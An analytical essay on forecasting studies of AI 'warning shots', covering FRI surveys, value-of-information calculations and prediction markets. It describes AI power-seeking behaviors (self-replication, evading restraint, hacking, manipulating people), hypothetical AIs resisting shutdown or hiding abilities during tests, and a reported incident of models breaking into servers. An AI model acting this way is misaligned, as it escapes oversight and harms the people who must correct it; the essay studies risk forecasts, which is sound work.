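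The skeptics and the concerned participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

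Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 "flash" questions, which took about ten minutes each, and four in-depth questions, which took about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened.

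### What counted as a warning shot

Three of the flash questions directly concern warning shots. The table lists their criteria, with damage in 2023 dollars, and each group's median probability.

| Question | What has to happen by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | An AI system causes "more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage" in three days | 17% | 3% |
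| Escalating warning shots | AI causes an event, or a series of related events, with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage in three days. Within three years, it causes another with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 9% | 0.2% |
| Power-seeking shutdown | Developers try, by choice or because a regulator makes them, to disable or destroy their own AI system, which cost at least $10 million to develop, after it shows "power-seeking behavior" at least once | 30% | 5% |

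Most of the failures Christiano and Shah had in mind would kill far fewer than ten thousand people. An embezzling AI wouldn't come close to that number, and even Shah's example of a major failure, an AI that blows up a rival's building, would probably kill fewer. The concerned group could therefore give 17% and still be nearly certain that smaller failures will happen.

The shutdown question has no minimum level of harm. It is about what an AI does and how its developer reacts, and any one of these behaviors qualifies if the AI does it autonomously:

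- acquiring a large amount of computing power
- opening or taking over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- trying to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrating the control system of a factory or of infrastructure
- acquiring, seizing or interfering with weapons
- spreading itself, or getting around attempts to restrain it
- hacking.

An AI that opens a cryptocurrency wallet before its developer switches it off counts the same as one that seizes weapons. Shah's scale had the same problem with its example of an AI that helps teenagers buy alcohol. Readers can therefore learn little from the 30% about how likely the concerned group thought a serious attempt to seize power was.

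The question tagged "Warning shot" has a harm threshold and a time period, but no judge and no definition of what it means for an AI to "cause" deaths. A forecaster could reasonably include deaths from a pathogen that a terrorist designed with a chatbot, or include only deaths caused by an AI acting on its own. The probabilities under these two readings could easily differ by a factor of two or more.

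The researchers later asked the escalation question again as an in-depth question and clarified most of what had been left undefined. On May 10, 2023, they specified that harm counts if an AI acts autonomously, or if the harm would have been impossible without major advances in AI. A terrorist's AI-designed bioweapon would qualify, but drone attacks in Ukraine wouldn't, because similar violence could have happened without AI. For an event to count, more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers had to believe that it would not have passed the threshold without AI developments after 2022. Six days later, the researchers also excluded financial losses such as a fall in a company's share price.

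An 80% majority is a strict standard. If a pathogen killed 200,000 people and three-quarters of the panel blamed AI, the event wouldn't count. The strictness matters most for disasters whose causes are hardest to trace, such as pandemics.

On the in-depth version, the concerned group's median fell from 9% to 5% and the skeptics' rose slightly, from 0.2% to 0.25%.

### How likely is escalation?

The escalation question and the warning-shot question overlap in a useful way. In any escalating pair, the larger event is big enough to be a warning shot by itself. (This assumes that the three-day limit applies to deaths as well as damage, which the wording of the escalation question leaves unclear.) So the chance of an escalating pair, given that at least one warning shot happens, is one probability divided by the other:

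- concerned group: 9% / 17% = 53%
- skeptics: 0.2% / 3% = 7%.

The 53% and 7% figures are probably too high as estimates of the chance that a first disaster leads to a worse one. The initial event in an escalating pair has to cause only $1 billion of damage, a tenth of what a warning shot requires, so such events must be at least as probable as warning shots. Dividing by a larger probability gives a smaller answer. If the concerned group had given 30% to an initial event of that size, the chance of escalation after it would be 9% / 30%, or 30%. Nobody asked the group for that probability, so 53% and 7% are best treated as upper limits. They are also ratios of medians, which may come from different people.

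Even so, both groups seem to have expected AI disasters to cluster. If warning shots occurred independently and at a steady rate, the worried experts' 17% chance of at least one would imply only a 1.5% chance of two or more, and the skeptics' 3% would imply about 0.05%. Their answers for escalation were six and four times as high, respectively. The lower bar for the initial event accounts for some of the difference. The rest may reflect a belief that one flaw can cause several disasters, or that a first disaster would reveal AI to be more dangerous than people had thought.

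The flash answers aren't stable enough to show whether the groups disagreed more about the chance of a warning shot or about whether society would contain the problem afterward. The concerned group thought a warning shot about six times as likely as the skeptics did, and escalation after one about eight times as likely, so the groups differed slightly more about containment. But if the in-depth answers of 5% and 0.25% replace the flash ones, the factor of eight drops to three and a half, and the chance of a warning shot becomes the larger disagreement.

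### Why a frightening but improbable event scores low

To compare questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of information (VOI) of each one for each forecaster, which is how much the forecaster should expect the answer to change their estimate of catastrophe. Call the event C and the catastrophe U. Participants gave P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), the chance of catastrophe if the event happens. The researchers inferred the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't happen:

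P(U|¬C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)].

A careless answer to any of the three questions therefore also distorts the probability inferred from them. In six of 647 sets of forecasts, this inferred probability was impossible even after the researchers asked for revisions. They dropped those six sets, along with seven that implied exactly 0% or 100%.

The VOI is the average size of the change, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

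VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × D(P(U|¬C), P(U)).

D measures how far a new probability a is from an old one b, and statisticians know it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

The logarithms, base 10 in the study's figures, measure proportional changes. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% would look tiny on an ordinary scale, but it doubles the risk, and the researchers thought it often mattered more than a move from 15% to 18%.

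A skeptic whose answers matched the group's medians on the in-depth escalation question would put catastrophe at 0.1% and give escalating warning shots a 0.25% chance. The skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 1.3% if the warning shots happened and fall to 0.097% if they didn't. D is 0.0093 for the rise and about 0.0000002 for the fall. Weighting these by 0.25% and 99.75% gives a VOI of about 0.000023.

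That number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers compared it with the value of the most informative question possible, whether the catastrophe itself will happen. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, learning that answer has an expected value of 0.0034. The escalation question's value is about 0.7% of this, a ratio called its percent of maximum.

The disasters would raise the skeptic's estimate of the risk thirteenfold, but the question scores less than 1% of the maximum because the skeptic is almost sure they won't happen. If the same person gave the disasters a 5% chance and kept everything else the same, the score would be about 17%. They would be just as alarming, but the skeptic would think them much more likely, and would also be more reassured if they didn't happen.

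The actual scores were lower still. On the in-depth escalation question, the median score was 0.01% of the maximum for skeptics and 0.22% for concerned participants. The skeptics' figure is well below the example's 0.7% because the example calculates one score from their median answers, while 0.01% is the median of their individual scores. The medians for skeptics and concerned participants were 0.01% and 0.41% on the flash warning-shot question, and 0.04% and 0.38% on the power-seeking shutdown question.

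For comparison, the best question resolving by 2030 for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For the skeptics, this was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more (1.15% of the maximum). For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Shah, would say that their own estimates had halved (2.43%). The ranking is rough because there were so few participants, and when the researchers repeatedly resampled them, the order of many questions below the top few turned out to be largely noise.

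VOI is a sensible guide to which question deserves attention now, but it doesn't measure how alarming an event would be. The researchers call an event a "red flag" if it would sharply raise someone's estimate, however improbable the event is, and the escalation question described a red flag for the skeptics. VOI also depends on the forecaster's own probability for the event, which may be in dispute. The researchers therefore recalculated the skeptics' scores using the concerned group's probabilities. The median VOI of the in-depth escalation question rose almost sixtyfold, from 0.00000048 to 0.000028. If the concerned group is right about how likely these disasters are, the skeptics should expect to learn much more from the next few years than they now expect to.

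### Would deaths persuade skeptics more than a test result?

The question that most reduced disagreement between the groups concerned METR, an organization (then called ARC Evals) that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the probability that METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The median concerned participant gave this outcome, which involved no deaths, a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%.

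After a credible test result, the median skeptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 1.0%. The figure for escalating warning shots, two disasters of which the larger might kill 100,000 people, is only slightly higher at 1.3%. Hubinger wouldn't call the test result a warning shot, since no deployed model has harmed anyone. Shah would, and the skeptics' answers give his broader definition some support.

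The effect on the overall disagreement was small, though. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, mostly because the concerned participant would worry a little less if testers found nothing by 2030.

### The reversal

The concerned group's answers about escalation changed direction between the flash version and the in-depth version. The next table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if each event happens and if it doesn't.

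| Question | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (flash) | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Power-seeking shutdown (flash) | 30% | 18% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Escalating warning shots (flash) | 37% | 23% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (in-depth) | 17% | 23% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

The median concerned participant saw escalating disasters as a very bad sign after ten minutes' thought, but as a mildly good one after an hour. The skeptics instead became four times as worried by the same prospect.

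The skeptics' reaction is easier to understand. They tended to argue that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of danger. Two large disasters within three years, the second worse than the first, would count against both beliefs.

The concerned group's answers are harder to interpret, partly because they varied so much. One participant put the chance of catastrophe at 90% if the disasters happened, and another at 6%. In a group of eleven with answers this far apart, a few changed answers can change the median a lot. The medians of 17% and 23% may not describe the same people. Any one person's overall estimate has to lie between their estimate if an event happens and their estimate if it doesn't, but both medians are below the group's initial 25%.

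If the reversal is more than noise, the wording may have caused it. A concerned participant who read the flash question might have pictured AI systems turning on people. The May 10 clarification made clear that a terrorist with an AI-designed weapon would also count, which is weaker evidence that AI systems have dangerous goals. A skeptic might have pictured an event that met the criteria only technically, such as a stock-market fall, which the clarifications ruled out. The same changes could have reassured one group and alarmed the other. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the more general problem that people who expect AI to be dangerous imagine worse events when they read a question than people who don't.

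The extra time may also have caused the changes. Two other in-depth questions had flash versions, which allows a rough check. On the METR question, the skeptics' estimate of catastrophe if the event happened also quadrupled, from 0.25% to 1.0%, so their increase on escalation may have come from thinking longer about what such a world would be like. But the concerned group didn't change direction on the METR question, or on one about whether the US government would adopt items from a list of 12 AI policies, so longer thought doesn't reverse their answers in general.

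The skeptics' answers to the policy question are also a reason to be cautious about flash forecasts. They gave a 15% chance that at least four of the policies would be in force by 2030, and later a 50% chance that the government would formally implement at least five by the end of that year. The extra months can't plausibly explain why they rated the harder condition three times as likely.

Wording and time might explain why people reconsidered, but not why a disaster that kills 100,000 people would be good news about the rest of the century. It could be good news only if it did something besides reveal danger.

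On the study's forum, a skeptic with the alias Blake discussed an AI that is told to book a dinner table and instead starts copying itself and resisting shutdown. Blake thought a limited incident like this could lower the risk if it caused enough alarm to provoke a response, but that continuing or escalating harm would be more worrying. Some concerned participants similarly expected a positive METR result to lower the risk by prompting new policies.

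The concerned group's behavior during the study supports this explanation. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Yet concerned participants often hadn't expected to change their estimates much if governments adopted particular policies. They may give society's response more weight than their flash forecasts implied, and an hour of thought may have made this apparent.

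One objection is that escalation looks like evidence of a failed response. If a disaster killed 10,000 people and a worse one followed within three years, whatever governments did after the first wasn't enough. A single warning shot ought to be more hopeful, but the concerned group's flash estimate was 32% if exactly one occurred, well above the 22% if none did. Nobody gave an in-depth forecast for a single warning shot, so it isn't clear whether that answer would have reversed as well.

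A disaster could also be reassuring even if nobody responds to it, because of what it reveals about the AI systems involved. Kokotajlo worried about AI that waits quietly until it can win. An AI that kills 10,000 people in 2027 and loses evidently didn't wait. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI systems will be this patient. If they are, the chance of catastrophe is 60% and the chance of escalating warning shots is 1%. If they aren't, those chances are 10% and 7% respectively. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 25%. If the warning shots happen, the chance that AI systems are patient drops from 30% to about 6%, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 13%, even if no government acts and the disasters don't otherwise affect the risk.

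At least one concerned participant, Ume (also an alias), reasoned this way about the METR question. A positive result would have lowered Ume's forecast from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a misaligned system with those abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so a system that did demonstrate them would probably be aligned.

Both mechanisms seem plausible, and the study can't separate them. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if an event happened, and that estimate combines the event's effects with what it reveals about the world. The researchers believe most participants answered this way, and they caution against inferring that participants thought an event would itself make the world safer or more dangerous. The 17% therefore doesn't show that experts expect warning shots to help. Testing whether they do would require separate forecasts of the response to a disaster and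 of the risk that remains after it.

The reversal also changed whether the question would bring the groups closer together. Based on the flash answers, learning whether the disasters happened would reduce the expected disagreement between the median pair by 1.0%, but based on the in-depth answers, it would increase it by 0.9%. If the disasters happened, the groups' in-depth medians would move much closer, to 17% and 1.3%. But both groups thought the disasters probably wouldn't happen, and a decade without them would leave the concerned group slightly more worried and the skeptics slightly less.

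### Has the shutdown condition been met?

Most of the study's questions run until 2030. The shutdown question may already have a positive answer, depending on how strictly people read it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and hacking is on the list of power-seeking behaviors. But the models were being tested on their hacking ability, so a judge would have to decide whether they acted autonomously. The criteria also require OpenAI to have tried to disable or destroy them, and don't specify whether switching a model off for a few days is enough.

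## Conditional trees: which warning shots experts find most informative

Another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), also includes the shutdown question, with a 2050 deadline. The researchers looked for the events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They began by interviewing 21 experts, most of whom had worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters.

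A conditional tree is a branching diagram of dated yes-or-no events. Each branch is one sequence of answers and ends with the probability of extinction that a forecaster would give after seeing them. In an hour-long interview, each participant first gave a probability of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI as a proximate cause. They then named an event, usually by 2030, that they thought was at least 10% likely and would raise their estimate a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they named a second by about 2050, and often a third by 2070. The interviewers found that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events even with the 10% minimum.

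The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and gave a shortlist to two groups. Eight superforecasters, all skeptics from the 2023 study, spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven worried experts had less time, so each answered three or six chosen at random, and no question got more than six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

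### One branch of the tree

Most of the results are ratings of single questions. Only the superforecasters went on to fill in a full tree, in which seven of them considered all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. A simplified version uses two of the four:

1. By 2030, does a panel of biologists think that someone could create an extinction-level pathogen within 70 years, probably for under $5 million?
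2. By 2050, does AI kill more than a million people, and does the world respond ineffectively?

The superforecasters started from a 0.94% chance of extinction. They gave a 2.82% chance that both answers would be yes, which would raise their estimate to 6.21%, or 6.6 times the starting figure. If both answers were no, it would fall by about half. The branch where both are yes contributes 0.18 percentage points (2.82% × 6.21%), nearly a fifth of all the extinction risk in the tree. With all four questions included, the worst branch raises the estimate to about 10%, and the best lowers it to about 0.3%.

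The starting figure of 0.94% is much higher than the 0.25% from the main survey in July 2023. By the time of the tree survey in early 2024, two of the seven forecasters had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. In a simple average of the seven, the 4.2% estimate would account for 0.6 percentage points, so the 0.94% mostly reflects one forecaster's view.

### What would count

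Three of the study's questions are particularly useful for thinking about severity. The first is about "administrative disempowerment", in which AI locks many people out of some part of ordinary life. It has a positive answer if, by 2030, AI systems in any one country do at least one of these things:

- keep at least 1% of the population from all or a "non-trivial fraction" of their financial assets for a year, or keep domestic owners from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for a year
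- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, if the country is a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months, through travel bans or by revoking documents such as passports
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to some type or area of housing or employment for a year.

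These are large numbers. In 2016, 3% of the US population was about 10 million people, while the US No Fly List had 81,000. The question covers misuse as well as misalignment, since a government that used AI to cancel the passports of 4% of its residents would meet the rule.

For the answer to the shutdown question to be yes, developers must still try "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" after it shows one of the power-seeking behaviors listed in the 2023 study. The deadline is now 2050, and the system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, half the earlier minimum.

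The question about large-scale deaths has three conditions, all of which must hold by 2050:

- AI systems cause the deaths of more than a million people, in one incident or in related incidents within a year.
- A panel of experts finds that nobody with even nominal control over the AI's relevant decisions intended the deaths.
- Within two years, a panel finds that the "collective global response" has reduced the probability of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%.

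The second condition excludes a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, which the 2023 escalation question would have included. The third is ambiguous, because 10% could mean a tenth of the original risk or ten percentage points. If the chance of a repeat was 8% and governments eliminated it, their response would be effective only on the first reading.

### High scores that depend on one person

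The researchers ranked the questions by percent-of-maximum VOI, the share of their uncertainty about extinction that forecasters should expect the answer to remove. The table gives each group's average probability for the event, the average factor by which the event would multiply their estimates of the probability of extinction, and the average VOI score.

| Question | Superforecasters: probability | Multiplier | Score | Experts: probability | Multiplier | Score |
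|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Power-seeking shutdown by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| A million deaths and an ineffectual response by 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | (no forecasts) | (no forecasts) | (no forecasts) |

For the superforecasters, the deaths question scored highest and the disempowerment question came second. Both scored well above the popular AI questions that the researchers took from forecasting websites, the best of which scored 0.28%.

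The 3.55% score for disempowerment comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so scenarios with this event made up half of their original 0.1% estimate. Improbable events usually score low, but this one scored 25% of the maximum for this person because it would raise their estimate a hundredfold. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. Three of them wouldn't have changed their estimates, and one would have become less worried.

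One strong opinion also produced the top score for the deaths question. McCaslin and colleagues defend using means by arguing that an outlier in a tiny group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That seems reasonable, but using means makes these scores hard to compare with the 2023 study's medians, which one person can barely affect.

The shutdown question looks like the superforecasters' most dependable choice. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, it beat other questions with deadlines from 2040 to 2070 in 87% of comparisons, against 67% for the deaths question. But none of the differences in mean score were statistically significant. Individual answers to the 2030 questions were also unstable. The superforecasters' scores had almost no correlation with those from the one-minute forecasts they had given two months earlier. In those earlier forecasts, the disempowerment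 question scored only 0.26%, mainly because the outlier hadn't yet taken such an extreme view.

The experts gave their highest score, 14.71%, to a question that isn't about a warning shot: whether, by 2070, there will still be no AI that does well on tests of general ability and that safety researchers trust to be aligned. They were not very worried by milder incidents. For one question, an AI from a leading lab that deceived people and caused just $10,000 of damage could be enough for a positive answer. The experts thought a positive answer 66% likely by 2030, but it would have raised their estimates of extinction by only about a tenth, presumably because they already expected incidents like this.

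### Harm and response in one question

The deaths question combines a disaster with a failure to respond to it. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions combine conditions this way, because adding a second piece of independent evidence usually makes a question at least slightly more informative.

Including the response to a disaster helps when writing a question whose answer would change people's minds, but it is a bad way to define the top level of a severity scale. Nobody could assign a disaster to that level until a panel had assessed the response, perhaps two years later. The levels would also no longer be in order of harm, because a disaster that killed ten million people and led to effective controls would rank below one that killed a million and led to none.

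Combining the deaths and the failed response into one event also obscures which of them is alarming. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction after a million deaths and a failed response might give either 9% or 1% after the same deaths and a good response. To find out, researchers have to ask for the probability of the deaths, the probability that the response fails if they happen, and the chance of extinction in each case.

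Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is a public forecast of the second of these, the probability that the response will be insufficient if the deaths occur. Its 23 forecasters put this at 75% in December 2024, and by October 2025 34 forecasters put it at 80%. If the superforecasters agreed with the 80%, their 6% for deaths and a failed response together would imply 7.5% for the deaths, whatever the response. Learning of the deaths would then bring their extinction estimate to at least four-fifths of what it would be if they also learned that the response had failed. Much of the apparent power of the combined question would therefore come from the deaths.

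A severity scale should therefore define its levels by what the AI did and tried to do, and record the response separately.

### Why disempowerment made experts more worried

After a disempowerment event, the experts would multiply their estimates of the probability of extinction by an average of 1.9, which would raise the group's estimate from 17% to about 32%. A shutdown by 2050 would raise the 17% to about 24%, and no shutdown by then would lower it to about 10%.

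Will Aldred, a reader on the EA Forum, found the disempowerment result surprising. He accepted that a warning shot probably means AI is more dangerous than people thought, but said it could also lead governments and AI companies to take the danger more seriously. He didn't see why experts would be confident that the first effect was larger.

The Forecasting Research Institute offered three possible explanations in reply. First, the sample was very small, with four to six experts per question. Second, experts may think that administrative disempowerment, unlike deaths or property damage, wouldn't provoke a useful reaction or would be especially hard to recover from. Third, the concerned group in the 2023 study, which overlapped substantially with these experts, would lower its estimate of the risk if escalating warning shots happened. The difference between the two results could be due to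 the wording, or the few experts who got the disempowerment question might have had little faith in society's response.

Only five experts answered, so the sample is too small to settle much. One of them would have tripled their estimate. Without that person the average multiplier is still about 1.6, so the experts' increase doesn't depend on a single outlier as the superforecasters' does.

The wording may matter more than the reply suggests. The expert who proposed the question wanted it to include an insufficient response, such as a bad workaround or "security theater". The final rule dropped this condition, but four of the five ways to satisfy the rule require the restrictions to last at least three months. If AI locks a tenth of a country out of the internet and the government fixes it in a week, the event doesn't count. The rule selects for cases where society was slow to respond or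 didn't want to. Experts could reasonably find such cases alarming and still think a brief, frightening failure would reduce the risk.

As in the 2023 study, the increase doesn't mean the experts thought the event itself would add to the danger, because the interviewers didn't require the links in a tree to be causal.

### The public versions

The researchers posted several of the questions online in August 2024 to get more forecasts. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* uses almost the same rule as the study. In December 2025 the price implied a 34% chance, close to the experts' 37%, but only five people had traded, betting a total of 65 mana, Manifold's play currency. New users are given 1,000 mana. Both the price and the amount traded were the same in March, so apparently nobody had placed a bet in nine months.

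Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had a forecast of 7.9% from 16 people in January 2025. Some of the difference may come from how people interpret the term, since anyone who forecasts from the title alone is answering a different question from the one the criteria define. One Manifold user objected that the criteria were far from what most people would call administrative disempowerment, which sounded more like an AI taking over a national government.

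The two sites' forecasts were closer on the shutdown question. For *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, the probability was 66% on Manifold in May 2025, with eight traders, and 70% on Metaculus in October 2024, with 12 forecasters. Both figures are higher than the experts' 54% and the superforecasters' 38%. They predate OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which could have moved the forecasts considerably.

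Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* covers the last step of the tree, the chance of extinction given each answer. In May 2026 it had two traders, and its prices were:

| Event | Extinction by 2100 if yes | Extinction by 2100 if no |
|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Power-seeking shutdown before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Insufficient response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 | 66% | 4% |

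The "no" column in the last row still assumes a catastrophe, but with an adequate response. For disempowerment and a shutdown, the prices imply, like the experts' forecasts, that either event would raise the risk, but they aren't very consistent with each other. With a 34% chance of disempowerment, the first row implies an overall extinction risk of 0.34 × 34% + 0.66 × 8%, or about 17%. The second row implies about 34% with a 66% chance of a shutdown, and at least 13% whatever that chance is. Yet the 76 forecasters on lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), the Metaculus version of the extinction question, put the risk at 2% in October 2025.

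Traders in a busy market could profit by correcting such inconsistencies, but with two traders and 230 mana at stake, hardly anyone has a reason to try, especially since people who bet on extinction can't expect to collect even if they are right.

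## The 2026 LEAP survey and a prediction market on major harm events

In the conditional-trees study, the groups were so small that one person could change an average. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to continue through 2028. In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists gave probabilities for two AI disasters, one that might kill only 50 people and another that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The answers show roughly how fast experts think the chance of a disaster falls as the death toll rises.

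### A harm event by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the US population. Not everyone answers every survey. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second one.

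In the ninth wave, panelists estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Most of the skeptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters, but here superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts did. These results are compatible, because someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still expect it to cause a smaller disaster. The public's lower figure fits a pattern from LEAP's first three waves, in which the public expected less AI progress than experts did in 71% of forecasts.

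An event has to meet only one of the two thresholds, and the financial one is much harder to reach. A single plane crash can kill 50 people, but $100 billion is nearly five times the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center used a much lower financial threshold in a study of terrorism. They defined a major AI-enabled attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, as co-author Stephen Casper explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). They took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would meet their damage threshold but not LEAP's.

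Panelists most often expected the harm to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Most of these don't require an AI with aims of its own. If an AI system miscalculated the load on a power grid and 50 people died in the blackout, that would count as a harm event, but it would provide little evidence about the deceptive AI that Shah and Kokotajlo were arguing about. A warning shot for misalignment could therefore be much less likely than the 62% forecast for a harm event.

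### When the first one might come

Panelists also said when they would expect the event, assuming that it happens by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the chance that it happens at all gives:

| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62% × 25% = 16% | 62% × 50% = 31% | 62% |
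| Superforecasters | 70% × 25% = 18% | 70% × 50% = 35% | 70% |

The products are only approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of an event by 2050 at 30%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2035, if it happens by 2050, at 50%, 20% and 60%. The medians are 62% and 50%, which multiply to 31%. But multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 15%, 12% and 54% for an event by 2035, and the median of those is 15%. The product of the medians would equal the true median if the three had ranked in the same order on both questions. To get the true median in every case, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers and then take the median of the results.

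This matters more when panelists disagree a lot, as LEAP's do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their early forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

Taken at face value, the experts' forecasts are close to what a constant yearly risk would produce. A 62% chance of at least one event between mid-2026 and the end of 2050 corresponds to about 0.04 expected events a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one would be 20% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035.

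A constant rate is a little odd, because AI will presumably run far more infrastructure in 2045 than in 2027. Perhaps experts expect safeguards to improve about as fast as AI spreads. Or they may be unsure whether AI is dangerous in this way. If they think a dangerous AI would cause a disaster fairly soon, each year without one should reassure them, which would offset the growing use of AI.

### A catastrophe, under slow and rapid progress

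The larger disaster is a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists considered it assuming either slow progress, which leaves AI in 2030 only a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid progress, which lets it match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table also includes the experts' medians without either assumption, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

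| Assumption about AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2030 and 2050, the middle row is about what you would get by giving rapid progress a 25% chance and assuming slow progress otherwise. For 2050, the calculation is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

AI models forecast a higher probability. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard of forecasts from four leading models. The median was 6% by 2050, and the forecasts also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

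LEAP had also used slow and rapid scenarios in its first wave, and its researchers reported one of the results incorrectly. They wrote in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But they had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress up to then.

Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a post on the EA Forum, that a predicted share of a vote is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

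The blogger titotal worked through the consequences with examples in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In a simplified version, a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panelist expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, well above the 23% the panelist believes. The best answer is 36% only if the scoring penalizes squared errors, as LEAP's did. If it penalized absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely outcome.

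At least one panelist admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the answers mean. By December 2, 2025, the researchers had corrected the report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". They defended the format by saying that a vote share can be checked in 2030, whereas people might never agree on whether progress had been rapid. They also said that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned one question out of 18.

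The ninth wave's harm and catastrophe questions asked for probabilities directly, so they don't have this problem. They are more open to Bouchard's original complaint that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which might push people's answers upward. This is less of a worry now. In the 2025 version of the slow scenario, AI in 2030 still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and AI had passed that point by late 2026. If the ninth wave's slow scenario was similar, the 1% is for a scenario that is already out of date, and the 2% and 5% are more useful.

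### How fast the risk falls with the death toll

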